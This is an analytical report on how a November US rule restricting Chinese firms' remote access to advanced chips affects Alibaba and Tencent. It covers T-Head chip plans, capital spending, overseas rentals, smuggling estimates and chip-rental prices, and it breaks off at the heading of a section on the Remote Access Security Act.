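Reports disagree about the date of the J900. Global Times reported that it would enter mass production in 2027, along with the V900. The transcript gives 2028, as do 凤凰网科技 and 第一财经's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026). Global Times most likely merged the two dates, since the Chinese sentence in the latter two reports lists the V900 for 2027 and the J900 for 2028 before a phrase about mass production that covers both. It is less certain that Wu promised mass production of the J900 in 2028, because in the transcript he says only that T-Head will "advance" the chip that year.

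The V900 matters most for the next year or so. Wu said it would have three times the computing performance of the M890, and that its supernodes would handle both training and inference of very large models. Mass production is planned for the first quarter, and Wu's date for clusters at scale is a quarter later. Before Alibaba can train on large numbers of V900s, the chips have to be built into supernodes, connected and checked for faults.

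The grace period for existing data centres abroad ends on 17 February 2027, six weeks before the second quarter begins. If Alibaba rents large Nvidia clusters abroad and their operators do not get licences, it could spend between six weeks and four and a half months with neither those clusters nor the V900 at scale. It would then have to train on M890s and whatever Nvidia chips it has in China. A delay to the V900 would extend this period.

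The dates also help explain why Alibaba would start on the M890 when the V900, which is three times as fast, is four and a half months away. With the same number of chips and the same utilisation, a run would take a third as long on V900s, so waiting for them would get it finished sooner only if it took more than about seven months on M890s. Most developers don't plan runs that long. Starting early also gives engineers time to fix the software, and much of that work should carry over to the next chip.

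### The case for designing chips, models and cloud together

Alibaba calls its approach "full-stack", meaning it owns every layer from the chips and data centres to the models and the applications built on them. In August, before the November rule, Alibaba (2026) quoted Wu as saying that the strategy had put the company "in a superior position" to benefit from growing demand for AI. His main claims on 19 November were that the strategy lowers the cost of computing and gives Alibaba an advantage in China's domestic supply of computing power.

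Part of the saving comes from not paying another company's profit. Nvidia's gross margin has been around 70% to 75% in recent years. At 75%, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. If T-Head could also make a chip for $10,000, Alibaba would pay less per unit of computing as long as the chip did more than a quarter as much work as Nvidia's.

But T-Head also has to recover the cost of designing the chip. If a new generation cost $1 billion to design, that would add $2,000 to the cost of each chip if T-Head made 500,000 of them, but $20,000 if it made 50,000. In the second case, the T-Head chip would need to do three-quarters of the work of Nvidia's to be worth making. The saving therefore depends heavily on volume, which is why Alibaba wants to sell T-Head's chips to other companies as well as using them itself. These numbers are illustrative and leave out electricity and buildings,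 which cost more when a company needs more chips for the same work. Wu expected the profit margins of the cloud and AI businesses to improve significantly by 2028 as Chinese supply grew.

The rest of the saving should come from fitting the chips and models to each other. A chip designer must decide years ahead how much memory to include, which number formats to support and how fast to make the links. A designer who knows what the Qwen team is planning can make those choices to suit its models, and the Qwen team can shape a model so its pieces fit the chip's memory and links. Wu argued that this would keep reducing the cost per unit of computing and make AI applications more efficient to develop.

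Alibaba's cloud business also helps by keeping the chips busy. When a training run ends, Alibaba can use the same chips for inference or rent them to customers. Its engineers can find faults in the chips during internal work before customers do. Wu said in August that, for now, most of the value in AI was in chips and cloud infrastructure, but that Alibaba would benefit wherever that value moved later, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*.

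The November rule strengthened one part of Alibaba's argument, security of supply. Washington can stop Nvidia from selling chips to Alibaba, and can now make it hard for a Malaysian operator to rent chips to it, but it has no such control over chips that T-Head has already delivered in China. T-Head still depends on other companies to manufacture its chips, though, so Alibaba now faces a different supply risk, which may be smaller.

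Google provides a good precedent, having trained its Gemini models for years on TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. But Google can use the world's most advanced factories, and it can buy Nvidia chips whenever they suit it better. Alibaba has less choice, and if a generation of T-Head chips turns out badly, the Qwen team may have to use them anyway. Wu gave no figures for the cost of training a model on T-Head or Nvidia chips, so the saving remains an expectation. According to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026), the advantage he claimed was within China's domestic supply chain. That is a more modest claim than an advantage over American companies that can buy the latest Nvidia chips.

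### What Alibaba is spending

Alibaba's capital spending in the September quarter was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), 60% more than a year earlier. The company attributed the increase to a faster expansion of computing power, higher prices for chip components, the ordinary processors it expects customers' AI agents to need, and the timing of purchases (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴：第二季度营收2715.2亿元，88VIP会员增至约6600万，闲鱼日活同比增长23%*). Because higher prices account for part of the increase, not all of the extra spending bought more computing power.

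The figure was about 25% below the 67.7 billion yuan that Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Q2 Revenue Rises 9% Year-on-Year, Slightly Beating Expectations* (2026) reported for the June quarter. Wu told analysts that Alibaba was moving past its period of heaviest investment in AI infrastructure. One lower quarter is weak evidence for that, especially since Alibaba itself cited the timing of purchases as a reason for the drop.

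Over a longer period, Alibaba's capital spending has clearly grown. Alibaba said it spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025. In the two quarters to September 2026 it spent 118 billion yuan in total, almost as much in half the time. It originally planned to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, and in November 2025 it was already considering more because it could not keep up with demand, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Its recent rate of spending is nearly double the plan's yearly average.

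Money does not look like the immediate constraint. Alibaba's free cash flow (cash from operations minus investment) was negative by 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, but it held 488 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments, enough to cover 14 such quarters. In August, Wu called the return on its spending on AI computing highly certain, according to 东方财富网's *阿里吴咏铭：平头哥芯片训练推理多样性国产第一* (2026). Alibaba does not say how much of that spending goes on T-Head chips, so the total indicates how much computing power it wants, but not how much will come from Chinese chips.

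### T-Head's planned listing

Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong, so it has a direct financial interest in a favourable account of the chips. Investors will value T-Head largely on its expected sales. If its chips can train leading models, it could sell into a market that Nvidia has dominated, with far fewer Chinese competitors than it would face selling chips only for inference. The claim that Qwen trains on T-Head chips is therefore very useful to Alibaba before the share sale. Wu had also promoted the chips in August, when he ranked them first in China for the range of training and inference work they could do.

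T-Head is probably large enough for its valuation to matter to Alibaba. VectorShift's *2026 q3 summary*, an automated summary of an earlier Alibaba earnings report, gives T-Head's shipments as 470,000 chips and its annual revenue as 10 billion yuan. Even if those numbers are right, they do not show how many of the chips are suitable for training.

This interest is a reason to discount Wu's broader claims more than the narrow one. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, where investors could sue if it had falsely told them that training was already under way. Predictions about 2027 and 2028 carry less legal risk, and "fully supporting" is too vague to disprove easily. Wu also volunteered some bad news on the same call, including that the rule would affect products in 2027. He had no obvious reason to do so if he only wanted to promote T-Head.

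The listing could eventually make the claim easier to check. Alibaba merged T-Head and its cloud business into one reporting segment in the June quarter of 2026, so its quarterly results do not show what T-Head earns or how much it sells to the rest of the group. A Hong Kong prospectus would have to include T-Head's own accounts, its dealings with its parent and how much it depends on its largest customers. It might not reveal how Alibaba trained any particular Qwen model.

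## Tencent's view that training slows but running models does not

Tencent has no chip subsidiary to sell to investors, and its president, Martin Lau, was blunter than Wu about what the November rule would do to training. Tencent held its earnings call on the evening of 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule. According to *小微日活3000万*, a commentary on the call (卫夕指北, 2026), the first question from Bernstein's analyst, Robin Zhu, was about the rule.

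### What Lau and Mitchell said

Lau called the restrictions "unfortunate". "It sets everyone back in China," he said, in Ganglani's account. He said training would suffer and the next version of Hunyuan might take longer to come out. 郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*, reported him adding that Chinese companies now had less advanced computing power available, whether they rented it or built it themselves. Lau did not say how long the delay would be, and Tencent had not announced a release date for the new version.

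The November rule explains Lau's complaint about renting better than his complaint about building. A Chinese company already needed a licence to put advanced American chips in its own data centres abroad. More recently, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. Lau was probably describing the combined effect of all three. If so, Tencent would still be short of chips for its own data centres even if BIS withdrew the November rule.

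James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said he saw no impact on the cloud business because it is "primarily running inference" today. He added that Tencent could now run this inference on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Lau agreed that domestic suppliers should be able to supply the chips for inference, particularly for Tencent's smaller models.

They said that Chinese chips can run Tencent's models now and that all Chinese companies will have to rely on domestic suppliers in the long run, but neither said that Tencent is training on Chinese chips. Lau gave no date for the move to domestic suppliers, and reports differ on whether he limited that prediction to inference. 钛媒体 (2026), in *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*, reports him saying that domestic suppliers will gradually take part in inference. Ganglani's English quotation does not limit the prediction to inference,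 so Lau presumably expects Chinese chips to be good enough for training eventually.

### Why smaller models make the inference claim plausible

Tencent's inference takes a lot of computation. WorkBuddy, its AI agent for office work, processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes, where N is again the number of parameters used for each token. If WorkBuddy's models used an average of 10 billion parameters per token, they would need 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day. In six days, they would use as many operations as the training run calculated earlier for a 100-billion-parameter model.

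This would keep about 58,000 chips busy at the speed of an H200 and 40% utilisation. The real number is probably much lower. An agent sends the same documents and instructions to the model repeatedly during a task, and the operator can store the results of processing them the first time. If nine in ten of WorkBuddy's tokens were such repeats, about 5,800 chips would be enough. Some of the work may also run on other companies' chips, because WorkBuddy uses many models that Tencent did not develop. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how "surprisingly limited" could be true of a very large service.

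Smaller models also ease the memory bandwidth bottleneck. At one byte per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model is 10 gigabytes. A chip with a third of the H200's memory bandwidth can read that 160 times a second, while an H200 can read a 100-billion-parameter model only 48 times a second. The weaker chip running the small model therefore answers a single user more than three times as fast, if the small model is good enough for the question. The small model also fits on one chip, so slow links between chips matter much less.

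Tencent's main example is Hy4 flash, a cheaper version of Hy4. Tencent released it as open source on the day of the call, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). Its price is 95% lower than Hy4's, according to 卫夕指北. If prices were proportional to running costs, the same chips could produce 20 times as many tokens with Hy4 flash as with Hy4. But when JPMorgan's Alex Yao asked whether cheap models would drag down what Tencent earns per token, Lau replied that Flash was for winning customers and the stronger models were for making money. Tencent may therefore be accepting a thin margin on Flash, or none, in which case the gain in tokens would be smaller.

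Mitchell also said that Chinese chips were producing far more tokens than Tencent had imagined possible a year earlier, 郑 reported. He did not say how much of the gain came from better chips and how much from better models and software, but either one reduces the number of chips Tencent needs.

Tencent is taking the same approach with Xiaowei, the AI assistant inside WeChat, which runs on a small model made for it. Xiaowei has 30 million daily users. Lau expected that even if Tencent opened it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users, it would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot app, had cost earlier in the year. He conceded that Xiaowei was less capable than Meta's assistant, Muse, but said this was deliberate and expected it to catch up within about 18 months. Cheaper inference will help because Tencent can run a larger model for the same money, but the larger model still has to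 be trained.

### Where training and inference overlap

Mitchell's claim has two qualifiers, "today" and "primarily". Besides running models for customers, Tencent rents them chips, and some of those customers may be training their own models. Revenue from chip rental grew by more than 30% in the third quarter. 卫夕指北 reports this as growth over the previous quarter, while 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) reports it as growth over a year. Cloud revenue as a whole grew 35% from a year earlier. The quarter ended on 30 September, seven weeks before the rule took effect, so its results don't show how the business will cope with the rule.

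Tencent has already lost some of its planned computing power. Mitchell said the company was leaving some of its prepaid computing contracts because of the recent change, and that it might recover some of the money in later quarters. He did not say how many chips the contracts covered. Even if Tencent meant to use those chips only for training, losing them makes every remaining chip more valuable, including those that now run inference.

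The overlap also gives Tencent ways to limit the delay to training. It could move inference from Nvidia chips in China to Chinese chips, then use the Nvidia chips for training. Tencent was among the first companies to receive H200s in August, and those are well suited to training. It could also use Chinese chips for the inference part of reinforcement learning. Tencent did not say on the call that it would do either. But if inference needs as few Chinese chips as Mitchell suggested, freeing Nvidia chips for training should be fairly easy, and the delay to Hunyuan should be smaller than the loss of rented chips alone would imply.

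Lau also said that Tencent had trained Hy4 very efficiently and that the efficiency of both training and inference was multiplying every year, so a model of a given quality should need less computing. But this also leaves Tencent with less waste to eliminate, so it can't count on making up for the missing chips by using the ones it has more efficiently.

### How quickly Tencent has been releasing models

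Tencent has released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. 卫夕指北 lists them, counting from February, when Tencent rebuilt its training infrastructure:

| Version | Release in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Hy3 preview | Late April |
| Hy3 | July |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August |
| Hy4 | 4 November |

The two-month figure counts previews as separate versions. A new generation took about four months, measured from one preview to the next. On that schedule, a preview of Hy5 would have come out around the end of December and the finished model around the beginning of March. 卫夕指北 wrote that the market had expected Hy5 at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and now expects it later. Tencent had not promised either date.

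The timing is awkward for Tencent because Hunyuan had only just caught up. Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard for AI agents, on 6 November, according to Tencent's results announcement. In June, Yao Shunyu, the former OpenAI researcher who runs Hunyuan, was still answering concerns that Tencent was slow in AI, and called AI "a long-term game" (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). Tencent had closed the gap through frequent releases. If Lau is right that the restrictions set back everyone in China, Hunyuan may keep its place among Chinese models while falling further behind American ones.

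### What 81.4 billion yuan bought

Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), 527% more than a year earlier. Forecasters had expected 55.4 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

The 527% increase overstates how sharply Tencent changed course, because its spending in the same quarter of 2025 was only 13.0 billion yuan, down 24% from the year before. Management attributed that drop to a change in the supply of AI chips and said its strategy had not changed, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. Spending still rose 54% from the second quarter of 2026, a large increase for three months.

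Tencent does not say how much of the money went on AI chips, or whose chips they were. Its results define capital spending as mainly computer equipment, parts and software, data centres, land, office campuses and intellectual property. They give one total for all of these. The clearest breakdown of the cash comes from 定焦One (2026), in *腾讯不佛了*, which separates three amounts:

- **81.4 billion yuan** is the value of the equipment and other assets that Tencent added in the quarter.
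- **65.1 billion yuan** is the cash it paid for capital spending. 定焦One attributes most of the difference to equipment that Tencent had paid for earlier, though some of it may be equipment that Tencent has received and not yet paid for.
- **About 86 billion yuan** is what it paid in advance for computing power in later quarters. Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, or plus 16.9 billion without these advance payments, and the difference between the two is 86 billion.

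Tencent therefore paid out about 151 billion yuan ($23 billion) in three months, more than half of it for computing power it had not yet received. These advance payments are the part most exposed to the rule. 卫夕指北 noted that Tencent counts them in its operating cash flow, where companies normally put rent and other running costs. Mitchell also said that the recent change was making Tencent leave some prepaid contracts, so at least part of the money was probably for rented chips, some of them abroad.

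Mitchell called the advance payments of the second and third quarters abnormally high and expected them to fall, because Tencent had signed the long-term contracts it wanted. He expected cash capital spending to stay near its current peak through 2027 and then decline. At 65 billion yuan a quarter, Tencent would spend another 325 billion by the end of 2027. It can't easily spend this on Nvidia chips while Nvidia is not shipping to China, so a large part will presumably go to Chinese suppliers. Lau said that once the infrastructure was built, Tencent could keep using it to train new models and generate tokens. He did not say which chips would do the training.

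The spending is hurting Tencent's profits but not threatening its finances. Adjusted net profit fell 6%, after growing by more than 10% every quarter for a year, according to 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). Tencent's new AI products, including Hunyuan, reduced its operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan. The company went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash in June to 13.7 billion of net debt in September, but it still held 526 billion in cash and deposits. Like Alibaba, it has enough money to buy more chips than are available to it.

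### Tencent's suppliers and its stock of chips

Mitchell said Tencent keeps adding computing power through the domestic supply chain, but he named no supplier. Its best-known partner is Enflame, a Shanghai chip designer. Tencent is one of Enflame's major shareholders and customers. Tencent also announced its own AI chip, Zixiao, in 2021, but that chip is for inference. Tencent has nothing comparable to T-Head's Zhenwu M890, so if it wants to train on Chinese chips, it will have to buy them from another company.

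For years Tencent could put that off because it had a stock of Nvidia chips. In November 2025 management told analysts it had a "sizable reserve" of them, Yicai Global reported. The company was using Nvidia's A100 and H100 abroad in its cloud and games businesses. Lau said at the time that Tencent had enough chips for its own needs and that the shortage limited only its cloud sales. "We actually prioritize internal use as opposed to renting it out externally," he said, according to *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*.

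A year later, the situation had almost reversed. In its results, Tencent attributes part of its cloud revenue growth to its decision to give customers more computing power, through model services and chip rental. Yet Lau now says Tencent's own training will slow. According to 卫夕指北, management said on the previous quarter's call that Tencent could resell its prepaid computing power for at least 30% more than it had paid, but would not.

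Tencent expects to be short of chips for training, yet it chose to rent more of them out. One explanation is that it made those decisions before the rule. Another is that many of the rented chips may be of little use for training a large model because they are old, slow or scattered across many sites. 卫夕指北 suggests that investors were also pressing Tencent to earn something from its spending, and that more efficient inference had left it with spare chips. If Tencent starts taking chips back from cloud customers in 2027, the training shortage will have reached its cloud business.

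### How Tencent's position differs from Alibaba's

The two companies disagree less about Chinese chips than their statements suggest. Both run inference on them, and both expect Chinese companies to depend on them for training eventually. Alibaba says it has already started doing so, and it can adapt the chip and the model to each other. Tencent has to take the chips its suppliers offer and write or adapt its training software for each kind. But it can choose among several designers and drop one whose next chip is poor, while Alibaba would find it much harder to drop T-Head.

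Tencent may also have to wait longer for good chips. T-Head's best products will go first to Alibaba and its closest partners, which are unlikely to include Tencent, a direct rival.

Mitchell saw no effect from the rule on Tencent's cloud business, while Wu expected it to affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027. The difference may simply reflect what the companies sell. Tencent's cloud mainly runs finished models, whereas Alibaba was still assessing what the rule meant for its cloud business abroad.

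Lau's statement about training is the more believable of the two companies' claims, because he had no chip business to promote and was giving investors bad news on a day when Tencent's profits had already disappointed them. But Tencent could also blame the restrictions if Hy5 is late for other reasons, such as a failed training run or a design that did not work. Mitchell's reassurance about the cloud business deserves somewhat more caution, since cloud growth is the main return Tencent can show on its AI spending so far.

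## How much computing power the rule takes away from Chinese companies

The available estimates come from outsiders, because Lau gave no figure when he warned about training, neither Tencent nor Alibaba has said how many chips it rents abroad, and BIS has not published a figure. Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) that in August BIS was still working out how Chinese AI companies lawfully rented Nvidia chips overseas, after a strong Chinese model called Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

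### What Chinese companies were renting

The most detailed public estimate is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in the spring of 2026. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A B300 equals about two and a half H100s by this measure.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
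| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |

Rented chips were the largest source, at about 36% of a total of 2.8 million. If the other three figures are right, the rental range puts that share between a quarter and a half.

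The rental figure is also the least certain of the four. The analyst gave each known cluster and region a range of possible sizes, added a guessed multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and had a computer draw from those ranges at random many times. All four big American cloud companies declined to say how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. A colleague who worked backwards from the computing power Chinese models require reached nearly the same total, but that supports the total of 2.8 million more than the split between rented and owned chips. The estimate also includes some rentals in American data centres, which the November rule may not cover.

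Chinese companies could probably use the rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubted it because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. The chips that exchange results at every step are in the same building, and a team in Hangzhou only has to send in data and code and collect the finished parameters. Lau expected slower training, which also suggests that rented chips were useful for it.

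The biggest known cluster is in Johor, where the American software and cloud company Oracle runs it for ByteDance, not for Tencent or Alibaba. Its size was the largest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that ByteDance and Oracle's largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. If it did, it would equal roughly 625,000 H100s in computing power, or three-fifths of the central estimate for all Chinese companies.

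Tencent's best-known rental is smaller. Zuhair, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Tencent gained access to Blackwell chips by renting them. Press reports in late 2025 said that Datasection, a Japanese operator with a site in Osaka, had about 15,000 of these chips. Even most of them would give Tencent about three times the computing power of the roughly 10,000 H200s that several large Chinese companies have each bought under licence. A cluster of 15,000 Blackwell chips is dozens of times over the rule's threshold.

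Smaller developers also rented chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to press reports from the same period. ChinaTalk's analyst included Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, but nobody seems to have published a chip count for them. That makes Alibaba's position abroad the hardest to estimate, even though it told investors the most about its chips in China.

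### What changed in November

Nvidia had started to limit Chinese rentals before the rule came out. It told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to five people who spoke to the Financial Times (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia's sales staff passed on the demand verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

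Some news reports, including *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), called this a revenue threshold. If that is read as revenue from outside China, a contract with ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary might count towards the 51%, but it presumably would not if the test is who the customer is.

An operator with 9,000 chips rented to Chinese companies would need to rent about 9,400 to other customers to comply with Nvidia's demand. One Singapore group said it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, according to Sputnik's *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same report. The complaint suggests that some Asian operators depended heavily on Chinese tenants, though the company had an interest in seeing the demand dropped. The rule has since superseded much of Nvidia's demand. A data centre with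 10,000 H100s could satisfy Nvidia by renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still be more than six times over BIS's threshold.

After the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and the server makers Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays these reports, mostly from the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, and adds that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. The halt stops Chinese companies from renting chips that would have arrived this winter, but the number of undelivered servers is a poor measure of how much computing power those companies lose, because the new licence requirement covers every customer in the four countries and some of the servers were probably for local companies with no Chinese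 tenants.

The price of renting a B300 for an hour fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The prices come from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that smaller cloud companies in Asia that had been "selling to Tencent and other companies" now had spare capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States.

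A fall of 7% is about what one might expect if a modest amount of capacity needed new tenants. ChinaTalk's central estimate of Chinese rentals is about 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading designers had supplied worldwide. But most existing tenants can stay until February, so the market has probably not yet absorbed most of the chips that Chinese companies may have to give up. The price had been rising for a year and was still 58% higher than in November 2025. Jain's company would earn money by matching those sellers with buyers, which is a reason for some caution about his account of a glut. Stan also cites a Taiwanese report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so demand for the chips was still strong.

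Some owners are selling their chips outright. Three people told CNBC that an unusual number of Nvidia chips were for sale, including thousands of B300s (Stan, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, 2026). Two of them said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, which is fairly direct evidence that the rule cancelled some planned capacity. The amount is small, though. If 5,000 B300s were for sale, they would provide about as much computing power as 12,500 H100s, a little over 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies rented. An offer for sale also doesn't show where the chips will end up, and some could still go to China.

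Prices inside China are arguably a better guide to scarcity there. In October, a set of B300s that cost about $600,000 on the international market sold for about $2.8 million in China, Sputnik reported. Accounts call the set a rack, but $600,000 is closer to the price of an eight-chip server than a 72-chip rack. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives the same Chinese price and reports that overseas rentals and compliant cards were both running short. By late November, a B300 server in Shenzhen cost up to $3.4 million. The large markup existed before the rule, so the rule can explain at most the rise since October. Even that is uncertain, because Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in the same weeks, and because $3.4 million is the top of a range while $2.8 million was a typical price.

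### The case that the loss is large

The 36% share probably understates how much Chinese companies relied on rented chips for training. Nearly half of the foreign chips they had bought lawfully, measured by computing power, were H20s, which suit inference much better than training. Many of the Chinese-made chips are also slower in practice than on paper, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Excluding Chinese chips, the H20 and AMD's equivalent, rented chips made up about 60% of the total. The rented chips were also often the newest, in large clusters that the operator could get repaired under Nvidia's warranty.

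The loss also grows over time, because two-year-old computing power is much less useful to a developer whose competitors keep adding more. Chinese companies were counting on new clusters abroad. Tencent, which had paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for future computing power, is now leaving some of its prepaid contracts. These exits, the undelivered servers and the suspended loans suggest that much of the planned growth has already stopped, before any known BIS decision on a licence.

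*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, has the best available forecast. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforced the rule on remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the American total would rise from six times the Chinese total to twelve times in 2027. In a more lenient scenario, where Chinese firms could rent computing power through the big American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at seven that year.

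If total American computing power is the same in both scenarios, Chinese firms have about 40% less computing power when the American lead is twelvefold rather than sevenfold. That loss comes from three measures together, so the remote access rule alone would take away less. Rhodium also expects Washington to do something in between the two scenarios.

### The case that the loss is limited

The rule does not affect chips already in China. Based on ChinaTalk's figures, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the spring, before the H200 deliveries began. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China does not need to match the American total and already has access to enough chips for a leading training run, which takes about 100,000 chips, the size of the first Colossus cluster. But the paper counts all the chips China has access to, and a training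 run needs its chips in one place and under one company's control. The paper also projects that a leading model will need millions of chips by 2030.

Chinese companies have bought some powerful chips lawfully. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 H200s at $25,000 to $30,000 each, less than a tenth of ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips. The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would equal more than half of ChinaTalk's figure, but its size is doubtful, and Beijing would have to let the chips in. Nvidia is not shipping any more for now.

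Chinese companies can also keep renting below the threshold. Stan reports that Malaysia has told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the rule. If all 117 were unconnected and each rented Chinese companies as many H100s as the rule permits without a licence, the total would be about 89,000. If they rented out B300s instead, the total would be equivalent to about 58,000 H100s. Either amount would be useful for inference, but not for training a leading model.

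Data centres in the United States could replace much more. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can lawfully build one there and use it from China. It can also rent from an American operator. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to do this. It may be difficult, however. American demand for chips is strong enough that Asian operators are trying to sell their spare capacity there, and an American cloud company that took on Tencent as a large new tenant would risk prompting Congress to close the loophole. The US government could also shut down a Chinese company's training runs more easily there than in any other country.

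BIS could reduce the loss by granting licences, but it has not said what would persuade it to. Rhodium's lenient scenario, in which Washington allows remote access through large American cloud companies, would be one way to reduce the loss while monitoring what the customers do.

The evidence is stronger for a large loss of future computing capacity than for a large loss of the capacity Chinese companies already had. The undelivered servers and cancelled contracts involved chips that tenants had not started using. Most of the existing clusters should still be running, and their future depends on what BIS decides in the next few months.

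### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Smuggled chips also reduce the loss, since a company that already has them in China does not need to rent chips in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

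Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's computing power, made two estimates and blended them. One started with chips that had allegedly left lawful supply chains and scaled them up for cases nobody had detected. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each one sold. They gave central values of about 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both have weak foundations:

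- Allegations involving two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China.
- The Megaspeed figure is the difference between about 136,000 chips that the company imported and 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China.
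- Nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch's range ran from 10% to 80%, and the total changes enormously depending on the answer.

ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is only a partly independent check. Its analyst took the number for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose method Epoch also used to estimate sales in China.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they use, have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. The same power would run fewer B300s, but they would have the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s. Both numbers are well above Epoch's central estimate, partly because SemiAnalysis's figure includes most of 2026.

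China could easily house that many chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres at over 24 gigawatts for all uses, and 1.5 gigawatts is about 6% of that. But SemiAnalysis sells most of its underlying data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check how it reached the total.

It has published some of the trade statistics behind its argument. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. This gap is weaker evidence of illegal trade than its size suggests. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first went, so a lawful server that travelled through a third country adds to the gap. Licensed H200s would too, because they pass through the United States. The customs category also includes ordinary servers with no AI chips.

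The average price is better evidence. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, more than servers going to the United States, and the price jumped in 2026. Few ordinary servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents if they were all Blackwells. But the statistics don't show which chips the servers contain, and some may be chips that needed no licence.

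Smuggled chips probably number at least in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, but they are a poor replacement for a cluster like the one in Johor. Many arrive in lots of a few hundred, Nvidia does not service them, and a buyer in Shenzhen pays several times the normal price. The supply may also be shrinking. According to Rhodium Group, BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November, and the halted shipments affect smugglers too.

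### The Remote Access Security Act

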